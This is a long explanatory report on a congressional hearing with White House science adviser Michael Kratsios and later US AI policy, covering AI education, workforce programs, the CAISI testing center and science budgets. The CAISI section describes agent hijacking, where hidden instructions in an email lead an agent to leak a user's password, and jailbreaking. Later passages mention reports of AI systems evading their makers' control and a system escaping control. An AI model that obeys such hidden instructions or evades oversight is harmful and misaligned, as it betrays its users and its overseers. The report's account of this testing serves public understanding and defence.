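Companies that sign the First Lady's Pledge to America's Youth promise resources for AI education. Kratsios put the number of companies at more than 250 in his written statement, and he told Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, that there were "over 200 commitments" from companies and other organizations.

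The value of the pledge is harder to determine. The statement described companies as "committing" hundreds of millions of dollars, but Kratsios told Rouzer, the North Carolina Republican, that partners had already "donated" free resources worth that much. He did not say how those resources were valued. If a company gave a million students a $20-a-month chatbot subscription for a year, it could report a gift of $240 million. The gift might cost the company far less, and some of the students would probably become paying customers.

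### Programs for workers and technicians

Kratsios also cited Labor Department grants, two NSF programs and a target for apprenticeships. The money and the teaching come from different places:

| Action | Who pays | Who delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential AI Challenge | Kratsios did not say | NSF takes applications, and the White House hosts finalists |
| Pledge to America's Youth | Companies and other signatories | The signatories, by giving schools free resources |
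| AI skills grants | Labor Department | Grant recipients, whom Kratsios did not name |
| NSF's program for technicians | NSF | Mainly two-year colleges |
| NSF's program for hands-on experience | NSF | Colleges and other grant recipients |
| Registered apprenticeships | Mostly employers, with some public money | Employers, often with colleges or unions |

In Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios first said the Labor Department had awarded "nearly $100 million" for AI skills training, and later "over 100 million". He may have rounded the same total in different directions. He did not name the grant program, so both figures are hard to check against the department's announcements. Either sum is small for a labor force of about 170 million people. If a course cost $2,000 per person, $100 million would train 50,000 workers.

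NSF's Advanced Technological Education program pays to train technicians in high-technology fields. Its Experiential Learning for Emerging and Novel Technologies program supports practical experience for people of any educational or professional background. NSF was running both before Trump returned to office. Kratsios said Congress should keep authorizing and funding them.

The apprenticeship target comes from another Trump order, on skilled trades, which Kratsios said called for more than a million apprenticeships a year. Apprentices earn a wage while they learn on the job and take classes. In registered programs, the Labor Department or a state agency approves the training. Apprenticeships suit the electricians and other skilled workers who build data centers better than they suit an office worker who needs a short course on using a chatbot.

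### Support and bills from both parties

AI education drew less partisan argument than most subjects at the hearing. Rouzer praised two universities and Cape Fear Community College in his part of North Carolina for teaching AI skills and asked how the government was working with such colleges. Kratsios talked about the task force and the Labor Department's grants. He named a program for community colleges only when Vince Fong, a California Republican, later asked about rural students.

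Fong was sponsoring the NSF AI Education Act and thanked Kratsios for working with him on it. The bill would let NSF award college scholarships in AI, arrange fellowships with companies and set up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. In 2024 the committee approved an earlier version, along with the LIFT AI Act, which would fund AI teaching in schools. Neither became law that year.

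Luz Rivas, the California Democrat who criticized the order on state laws, had a bill, the AI for All Act, that would require a national strategy for AI literacy, meaning the ability to understand AI and use it safely and effectively. She asked Kratsios what role he saw for Congress. He listed the administration's programs, including apprenticeships and fast retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. When she asked again, he said Congress could support the task force, identify the programs that worked best and write them into law, but he did not endorse her bill.

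Kennedy, the Utah Republican, was working with a Democrat on a bill to bring more science and technology teachers to rural areas. Kratsios agreed that teachers needed help before they could teach AI, and said the task force was putting a big emphasis on them.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked what AI developers should have to do to keep children safe. Kratsios again pointed to the task force, on the grounds that children who understand AI can use it more safely. Lessons may well help, but they make children and their schools responsible for safety and don't answer Whitesides's question about developers.

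### Bonamici's objections

At the subcommittee hearing, Bonamici told Kratsios, "We can't lead in AI by building faster and training slower." The plan called for the Education Department to prioritize AI skills in its funding, yet the administration was trying to close the department. She asked how the closure would affect this work and what OSTP would do to produce guidance that schools could use.

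Kratsios did not answer the question about the Education Department. He described the task force, the challenge, the pledge and the Labor Department's grants. Bonamici replied that she was skeptical of relying on industry to train teachers while the government cut funding for teacher training and education research.

There is a good case for using companies' help, since they know their products and many school districts cannot afford to develop AI courses. But a company that sells AI to schools has little reason to teach teachers when not to use it, which is one of the things Kratsios wanted students to learn. Independent research on which tools help children learn would let schools check companies' claims, so cuts to that research strengthen Bonamici's objection.

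She also asked how the government would keep its goals for AI teaching and apprenticeships from becoming an "unfunded mandate", a duty that Washington imposes without paying for it. Kratsios called this a great point and cited the order on apprenticeships, which sets a target but provides no new money.

Only Congress can abolish the Education Department, but the administration has since moved some of that department's work to the Labor Department, which was administering several of its grant programs by July 2026. *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation* (Freking, 2026) reported that this caused a dispute at the confirmation hearing of Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary. Democrats doubted that the move would improve results, according to *Labor nominee defends administration's strategy for shifting Education Department work*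 (Miranda, 2026). Sonderling said his department was providing administrative support and not taking over education policy.

The move could help AI training if it brings school and job programs closer together, but it could also hurt it because the Labor Department has less experience with schools. Bonamici's question about disruption was therefore still open six months later.

### The AI Workforce Research Hub

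Bonamici asked what the plan's AI Workforce Research Hub would measure and when Congress would see results. Kratsios said he was not familiar with "that particular program" and would check with the Labor Department.

The plan recommended the hub, and the Department of Labor publicly committed to it the day the plan came out. Sonderling, then the deputy secretary, wrote in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*, a post on the department's blog, that the hub would launch in January, the month in which Kratsios testified.

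The hub's job is to find out how AI is changing work. Under the plan, the Labor Department leads it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), it is supposed to publish regular analyses, prepare scenarios for smaller and larger effects of AI, and advise on education and workforce policy. Its subjects include:

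- how many employers use AI, and whether it makes their workers more productive
- which jobs and skills employers want more or less of
- what workers experience as their jobs change

GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* notes that some economists expect AI to change employment only a little at first, while others, along with several leading AI companies, warn of large effects within one to five years. It explains that a government that prepares for the wrong case could leave people who lose their jobs without help, or train too few people for the jobs AI creates.

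Existing statistics are poorly suited to measuring AI's effect on hiring. Fewer people and businesses now answer Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, and the results can lag behind changes in hiring. A payroll company might see within weeks that firms using AI were hiring fewer junior accountants. Researchers would still have to compare those firms with similar ones that had not adopted AI, because high interest rates or weak sales could also explain the drop.

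The hub missed its January date. In April, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that it would open in "the coming months". By the summer, the department's official web page, *AI workforce hub*, listed 41 founding partners that had promised data or insights, but still described the hub's work in the future tense. Kratsios is quoted on the page calling the hub the administration's "most ambitious effort to understand how AI is reshaping the American economy".

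The partners include job sites, payroll and staffing companies, large employers such as Walmart, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Their records could show changes that government surveys miss. But the AI developers have a commercial interest in the hub's findings, and sites such as LinkedIn cover office workers better than farm workers. Stockton called labor unions a "really important stakeholder", though none of the 41 partners is a union.

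In late August, Sonderling said the department had signed data-sharing agreements with many technology companies and would publish the findings. "The government does not have the data," he said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). A month earlier, a bipartisan pair of senators was also pushing for more and better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

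People also have to trust the results. Trump fired the head of BLS in summer 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data. Economists of differing politics warned that such interference could damage confidence in the bureau, one of the agencies the hub depends on.

### Begich on the purpose of work

Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked whether Kratsios's teams discussed the possibility that AI would replace the purpose of work as we know it. He said the internet had given people a layer for communication and data, but AI was a "cognitive layer", and people had a rational basis for fearing that it would displace their purpose.

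Kratsios said AI empowers American workers by letting them do their jobs better, faster and more safely, and by giving them time for more demanding tasks that they find more rewarding. He added that there was "a lot to consider" as the technology advanced, and that AI agents would affect how people work.

His answer fits a nurse who uses AI to write up notes and spends the time saved with patients, but it fits less well if AI also takes over the demanding tasks. A translator who now only corrects a machine's drafts may keep the job and the salary but lose the part that made the work satisfying. Begich's concern covers this kind of loss, which would not show up in employment figures alone. The hub might detect it if it studies workers' experience as well as the number of jobs.

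Sonderling shares much of Kratsios's optimism. He told Axios that he expected AI to assist workers and create new jobs, and wrote in his blog post that the speed of change would probably be a greater challenge than job loss. If he is right, retraining is especially important, because workers may have to learn new skills more than once.

### Training since January

The Labor Department published an AI Literacy Framework in February 2026. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* reported that the department's new AI workforce hub would include the framework and other resources from the department and its partners. The hub would therefore offer training materials as well as research.

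In April, the Department of Labor (2026) announced an agreement with NSF to prepare workers for AI and study its effects on jobs. The agreement accompanied an NSF program, TechAccess: AI-Ready America. NSF proposed to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 coordination hubs in the states and territories, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. That averages $4 million per hub. The hubs are meant to connect workforce agencies with schools and training providers, so the number of people they help will depend largely on what those providers offer.

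According to the Wilson Center, the Labor Department also opened a website for AI-focused apprenticeships and announced about $50 million in retraining grants called Rapid Reskill. That is about half the sum Kratsios cited in January, but the two figures may describe different grants.

Sonderling said in August that there were 530,000 active registered apprentices, which Axios described as about halfway to Trump's goal. If the goal is a million new apprentices each year, as Kratsios's answer suggested, the department is further away than that, because the 530,000 include people who started in earlier years. The total covers all registered trades, so it does not show how many apprentices are learning to use AI or build data centers.

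On the AI training grants, the Wilson Center found much more evidence of published guidance and announced funding than of trained workers. Few people could have finished a course by August with money that the department announced in 2026. But Kratsios said the department had awarded about $100 million before the hearing, and some of the people trained with that money should have finished by August.

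## Testing AI models and setting standards

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute tested some models before their release, including two jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a month later the AI Action Plan gave it more work. Kratsios did not mention CAISI in his written statement, but members of both parties brought it up at the hearing.

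### CAISI's six tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to:

- write guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards
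- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and track who uses foreign AI
- look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- develop testing methods with other agencies, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and OSTP
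- oppose foreign regulation that burdens American technology, and promote American standards abroad

Much of this continued the old institute's work. A task force on AI and national security founded by the institute also continued to operate, and NIST counted more than 10 participating agencies by May 2026. The main changes were greater attention to foreign AI and an instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks". Kratsios similarly distinguished between proven and hypothetical harms in January.

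### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

The plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. At the hearing, Obernolte praised CAISI's report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Private benchmarks are harder to game because developers cannot train models on questions they have not seen.

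CAISI also tested security against agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. An agent asked to summarize the email might then send the user's password to the attacker. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards.

| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
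| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
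| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

The hijacking tests took place in a simulated environment, so they show a weakness but not how often criminals exploit it. Because the last test checked only for one government's narratives, it provides little evidence about any slant in American models. Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

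CAISI's later work was less favorable to American companies. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, but CAISI estimated that its abilities were about eight months behind those of the best American models.

To make that estimate, CAISI treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

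DeepSeek reported that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. A buyer deciding between the two companies' models would have struggled to discover this without an independent tester.

### Writing CAISI into law

Obernolte told Kratsios that CAISI's evaluations give regulators a shared "toolbox", so each agency does not have to invent its own tests. He thought it unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new body for a long-term job, and asked whether Congress should make CAISI permanent.

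Kratsios called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and praised its move from safety to standards. He said it should focus on what NIST does well, because good standards help AI spread across industries. He did not say whether Congress should pass a law.

Obernolte had a strong argument, since Lutnick had remade the AI Safety Institute by announcement and a later secretary could do the same to CAISI. But AI changes quickly, and a detailed list of duties in a statute could soon be out of date. A law could avoid this by guaranteeing CAISI's existence and independence while letting it choose its tests.

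Obernolte said that his forthcoming Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in law. He and Trahan published a draft in June 2026, but the act does not appear to have become law by early December. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to start again under Democratic majorities.

### Frontier models and specialized models

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, asked how the government should support work on AI's risks without resorting to bans. Kratsios wanted NIST and CAISI to develop the metrology, or science of measurement, for evaluating models. People relying on a medical model, for example, would then know that someone had tested it.

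Sarah McBride, the Delaware Democrat, asked about the READ AI Models Act, which she had introduced with Obernolte. The bill would have the government develop a standard format for documents describing a model's safety, performance and risks. McBride compared the format, which developers would use voluntarily, to a nutrition label. A hospital choosing between two models could look for the same information in the same place, instead of comparing one company's marketing with another's technical paper.

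Kratsios said such ideas were worth working on but did not endorse the bill. He complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He expected most businesses to use smaller models fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular job. He thought the best thing NIST could do was give each industry a way to measure its own models.

This makes sense for most everyday uses. A bank can't tell from a high score on math problems whether its fine-tuned model can spot fraud in the bank's own records. It needs a method for choosing test cases, counting mistakes and deciding how many are acceptable.

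However, frontier models need attention because abilities that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon are likely to appear in them first. Many specialized models are also adapted from general ones and can inherit their weaknesses. If the original model obeys instructions hidden in an email, a version trained on insurance claims may do so too. The AI Action Plan called for government evaluations of frontier models, so Kratsios was playing down one of the plan's priorities.

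McBride's bill could serve both purposes, since a common format could cover a frontier model or a small medical model. Neither her bill nor the Great American AI Act appears to have passed by early December.

Kratsios was more definite about test beds, secure places where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic conditions. Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked how these would help American competitiveness. Kratsios said researchers need to try something, see what happens, then go back to the laboratory and adjust it. He said NSF had funded a few AI test beds and was looking to fund more.

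### Standards for AI agents

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, expected AI agents to take over much of finance and commerce. One person's agent might negotiate with another's, and both would need rules for handling private data, keeping records and making binding contracts. Foster called the existing standards "a mess", with at least six competing ones from groups including Anthropic, Google, IBM and the Linux Foundation. He wanted NIST to bring these groups together, but not to write the standards itself.

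In one of his warmest responses to a Democrat's proposal, Kratsios agreed that NIST had a very important role and said his team had been discussing the subject recently.

Foster also wanted Americans to be able to prove their identity securely with a phone. He said that when one AI agent contacts another, it first has to establish which person authorized it and is legally responsible. He said that other countries had adopted digital identity standards that NIST developed under President Barack Obama, but the United States had not. He blamed the lack of a secure digital ID for hundreds of billions of dollars of fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic. Foster moved on to chip exports before Kratsios could respond on digital identity.

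By February 2026, NIST had started an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST says the initiative should let agents work securely on their users' behalf and "interoperate", meaning work with other companies' systems. That closely matches Foster's first request, but getting the companies to agree is harder than getting a government initiative, because each company benefits from a common standard but benefits more if the standard is its own.

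### "Bias" in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that helps organizations identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, described this as revising the framework "to remove bias and discrimination" and asked how the changes would keep government guidance neutral. Kratsios said that "political rhetoric" devalued NIST's work and that he wanted the agency to focus on scientific measurement and standards that all innovators could use.

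Babin's wording could confuse a reader because the framework is partly about bias in AI systems. If a skin cancer detector misses twice as many tumors on dark skin as on light skin, engineers call that bias, and they can measure it whatever their political views.

The best argument for the revision is that companies follow voluntary guidance only if they trust its source. A company that sees the framework as one party's agenda may ignore the rest of its advice, including on security. But choosing which risks to delete is also a political decision, and misinformation is a practical problem for a company whose chatbot gives customers false answers. NIST could keep the trust of both sides by describing such errors in neutral terms and keeping the tests for them.

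NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by September 30, 2026, 14 months after the plan came out. On that date, its website still listed the existing framework, along with a concept note for a profile that would apply it to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

### Self-improving AI and superintelligence

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said he was generally enthusiastic about AI but asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system good enough at AI research helps build a better system, which then does the research faster and builds a still better one. If this happened quickly, AI could surpass human experts before governments had time to respond. Whitesides said it was "probably irresponsible not to have a plan".

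Kratsios wanted federal research on the problem but opposed regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way". Whitesides replied, "We'll see," and said the future of the human race was at stake.

Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat, returned to the subject later. He said that developers grow AI systems through training more than they design them, and that even the best computer scientists do not know exactly how the resulting networks work. He thought Congress should be worried because some of those scientists were. He warned that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow". He then turned to state laws without asking Kratsios about these concerns.

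Kratsios's position has advantages. Lawmakers who regulate a danger before they understand it may restrict the wrong thing, and small companies may pay for rules that make nobody safer. Research can show which warning signs matter and which safeguards work. But waiting for proof suits harms that start small and can be reversed. A faulty diagnostic tool may injure some patients before regulators withdraw it, but if a system escapes its developers' control, it might be too late to correct the mistake.

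Whitesides had also asked for a plan, which would not have to involve regulation. The government could decide in advance which test results would cause concern, who would tell the president and how quickly a developer could shut a system down. Kratsios offered research but no such plan.

### The June 2026 order

Less than five months later, the administration moved much closer to what Whitesides wanted when Trump signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on June 2. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reported that the order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

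The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

That is a large change from January, when Kratsios thought frontier models received too much attention. The effect on Anthropic was much the same as regulation, but with less notice. A statute would normally tell a company what standard it had to meet, who would decide and how to appeal. The administration could still say that it had not regulated hypothetical harms, since Congress had passed no new law and the framework was formally voluntary.

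Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York raised this problem in a letter that summer, shortly after a deadline for putting the voluntary reviews into practice, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The U.S. Senate letter (2026) called for a framework in law, so that companies and their customers would understand the rules, and asked for an explanation of current policy within 30 days. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the testing framework.

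Trump asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. Six frontier developers joined. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, would put the pact into effect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new AI czar, may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards. It would know the technology well, but its members would be writing rules for themselves. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

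### CAISI loses its director and much of its public role

CAISI had a difficult year despite the new interest in frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

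In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd (2026) noted that the order assigned work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. He wanted CAISI to resume publishing, which his office said would help maintain America's competitive edge.

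CAISI still published an assessment during the pause, on July 17, of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in overall ability to an American model from about six months earlier. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping users develop cyberattacks. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

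Even so, CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models by August, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). It had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, for censorship, and NIST reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The halt is surprising because the plan had called for research on Chinese models' alignment with official talking points.

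Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, left in July after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one had given a reason. In a letter to Lutnick, California Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors, and asked why. The head of NIST has since served as CAISI's acting director.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's September order on terminology. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If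 the report is right, Kratsios now helps run the government's testing of frontier models, which he thought were getting too much attention.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), citing two former government officials, reported in November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties could bring the center more influence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry.

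Publishing the results would ease that fear, because outside researchers could check them. Some findings, such as detailed instructions for a cyberattack, should stay secret. But the center's DeepSeek and GLM reports gave scores and methods without helping attackers much, and it could do the same for American models. Kratsios wants businesses and hospitals to adopt AI, and published results would give them better evidence for choosing a model.

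## Budgets, staff and chip programs at the science agencies

In January, Democrats mainly objected that the administration was shrinking the agencies it needed to carry out the AI Action Plan. Kratsios's own office is too small to do those agencies' work. It had a budget of $8 million and an estimated 33 staff positions in fiscal year 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a later hearing with him.

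Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the 2026 budget had "slashed" NIST's funding by $325 million and was eliminating 500 jobs in its laboratories. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST had fired more than 400 employees and NSF had lost over a third of its staff. George Whitesides of California called the treatment of American science "reprehensible" and feared a second round of proposed cuts was coming.

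Stevens was describing a proposal that Congress was about to reject, whereas Subramanyam was describing people who had already left.

### What the president asked for and what Congress gave

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which shows what the administration wants but provides no money. Agencies can spend only what Congress gives them in a law called an appropriation, and Congress often ignores the request.

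The $325 million that Stevens cited matches the cut requested for 2026. McKenzie reported that the administration wanted to cut NIST by 28%, which is about $324 million of its 2025 budget. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) also describes the cut as a proposal and links the 500 jobs to it. But Stevens's wording could have led listeners to think that NIST had already lost the money.

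Six days before the hearing, the House had voted 397 to 28 for a bill without that cut. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the White House had supported the bill, and the Senate passed it the day after Kratsios testified. Trump signed it on January 23, according to FAS's *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026).

The table shows the results in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 budget | 2026 budget | 2027 request | House committee's 2027 bill |
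|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | About 1,000 |
| NIST without one-time projects | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | About 1,000 |
| NSF | 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |

NIST's 2026 budget rose about 2%, excluding about $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had requested, many of them outside NIST's normal work. Those projects make the total increase look huge. NSF's budget fell about 3%, though the administration had asked for a 57% cut.

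Congress also required NIST to spend at least $55 million of its 2026 funding on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI's work. It gave NSF $30 million that year for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing resource that Obernolte wanted to write into law.

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for a second round of cuts, as Whitesides had predicted. It proposed cutting NSF by 55% and NIST by 54% in 2027. Leaving out one-time projects, the NIST cut would be 28%, the same percentage the administration had proposed the year before. NSF estimated that under this budget it would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%.

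House Republicans wanted smaller cuts. The Appropriations Committee approved their bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would cut NSF by 20%, as COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) shows. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) put the cut to NIST at $160 million, apparently without counting the one-time projects. Congress does not appear to have passed a final 2027 bill for either agency by early December.

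### Did the administration protect AI research?

Kratsios defended the 2026 request to Brian Babin, the full committee's Republican chairman. He told Babin that AI was "the one area" where proposed funding had stayed consistent while the administration tried to "right size" the budget. His claim was about the administration's request, so the money Congress later restored does not affect it.

In its 2027 request, the administration more than kept to this policy at NIST. It asked for $73 million for AI work, up from $56 million, and for 34 new staff positions. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI, raising its budget to $27 million. But NIST would lose $28 million for quantum technology and $19 million for biotechnology, which the administration also calls critical.

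The administration requested $655 million for AI at NSF, less than the agency had planned to spend in 2025. AI would still make up about a sixth of NSF's smaller budget, so it would be a priority but not fully protected from cuts.

Kratsios's claim also covers only research that agencies label as AI. A graduate student who works on statistics or computer chips may contribute to AI later, but the grant that pays the student could come from another part of NSF's budget. NSF's education account would shrink by 54%. That account funds the Advanced Technological Education program, which Kratsios had urged Congress to support.

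### Staff losses and the US Tech Force

Kratsios did not dispute Subramanyam's figures for staff losses. The NSF account that pays for employees and support services fell 21%, from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026. That is consistent with a much smaller staff, but it does not prove Subramanyam's claim that a third had left. He said NSF had "lost" these people, which could include resignations and retirements as well as dismissals.

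An agency can lose staff even when Congress holds its budget steady, because managers can dismiss people or leave jobs vacant. The 2026 spending law requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs. This gives members of Congress time to object but does not prevent the layoffs.

Kratsios compared the agencies to businesses, which regularly review whether they have the right people for their goals. He said some agencies had been misdirected when the administration took office, and that the public deserved leaders willing to make hard decisions to "right size" them. A new administration can reasonably move staff to its own priorities, but the AI Action Plan had given NIST more to do, and Kratsios did not identify any jobs there that were no longer needed.

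Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit technologists while it was firing others. Kratsios called these "separate issues" and talked about the US Tech Force, a program run by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Under the program, companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir let employees work for the government temporarily and guarantee them a job when they return. Subramanyam saw it as the latest version of earlier programs such as the US Digital Service, but Kratsios said the companies' commitment made it different.

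Kratsios cited 35,000 expressions of interest in the program. These are a sign of demand, but filling in a form is much easier than moving to Washington for a government job. When the program began in December 2025, the administration planned to recruit about 1,000 people, so most of the 35,000 could not have joined. No official count of hires appears to be public.

The program could bring in skills that agencies lack. A software engineer from Meta might greatly improve a website for benefit claims, the kind of work Subramanyam had in mind. But that engineer could not easily replace a NIST physicist who has spent 20 years measuring the properties of computer chips. Temporary staff also leave just as they have learned how an agency works, and some will return to companies that sell to the government.

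### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

Stevens used much of her time to defend NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), a national network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The federal government pays part of the cost, and state governments, fees and other sources cover the rest. A center might help a factory with 40 workers choose cameras and AI software to find defective parts, a task for which a large carmaker could hire its own specialists.

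Stevens had seen the program at work during the 2009 rescue of the auto industry, when she was at the Treasury Department. She said that every dollar spent on MEP produces $18 of economic output and that Michigan's center created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024. At $18 per dollar, MEP's $175 million federal budget would generate more than $3 billion a year. The true effect is difficult to measure because it depends on how much of that output and how many of those jobs manufacturers would have had without help.

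She asked Kratsios to commit to making MEP central to the national strategy for advanced manufacturing, along with Manufacturing USA, a network of research institutes that companies and universities share. Kratsios deferred to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs MEP. But according to Stevens, Congress had assigned the strategy itself to the National Science and Technology Council, which is part of Kratsios's own office.

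Congress kept MEP's funding at $175 million for 2026 and barred any reduction in the number of active centers. At least 85% of the money must go directly to the centers. Three months later the administration proposed ending the program in 2027, along with 89 NIST jobs. The centers would have to support themselves, and NIST would use leftover money for an "orderly shutdown". Excluding the one-time projects, closing MEP accounts for more than half of the proposed cut to NIST.

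The smallest manufacturers would find it hardest to pay the full price for advice, and they are also the least likely to employ anyone who understands AI, though there is a case for charging manufacturers for advice that makes them money. The administration did ask Congress to keep Manufacturing USA's regular funding at $37 million.

### The canceled chip institute in Durham

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about SMART USA, a Manufacturing USA institute in her district. The Department of Commerce had awarded the institute $285 million as part of a planned investment of more than $1 billion. Its researchers were to develop digital twins, computer models of machines or factories that engineers update with data from the real ones. An engineer could test a new setting for a chipmaking machine on its digital twin without risking a batch of expensive silicon wafers.

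This closely fits the AI Action Plan, which, as Foushee told Kratsios, calls for the government to speed up the use of AI in semiconductor manufacturing. She said the institute had attracted more than 120 partners, including Nvidia.

Lofgren and Stevens (2025), in a letter to NIST's acting head, wrote that the competition to choose the institute opened in May 2024 and ended with an award in January 2025, just before Biden left office. The new administration canceled the award in December 2025. Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025) reported that SMART USA learned of the decision on December 10 and was told it was "for convenience", which usually means the government is ending an agreement without accusing the other side of breaking it.

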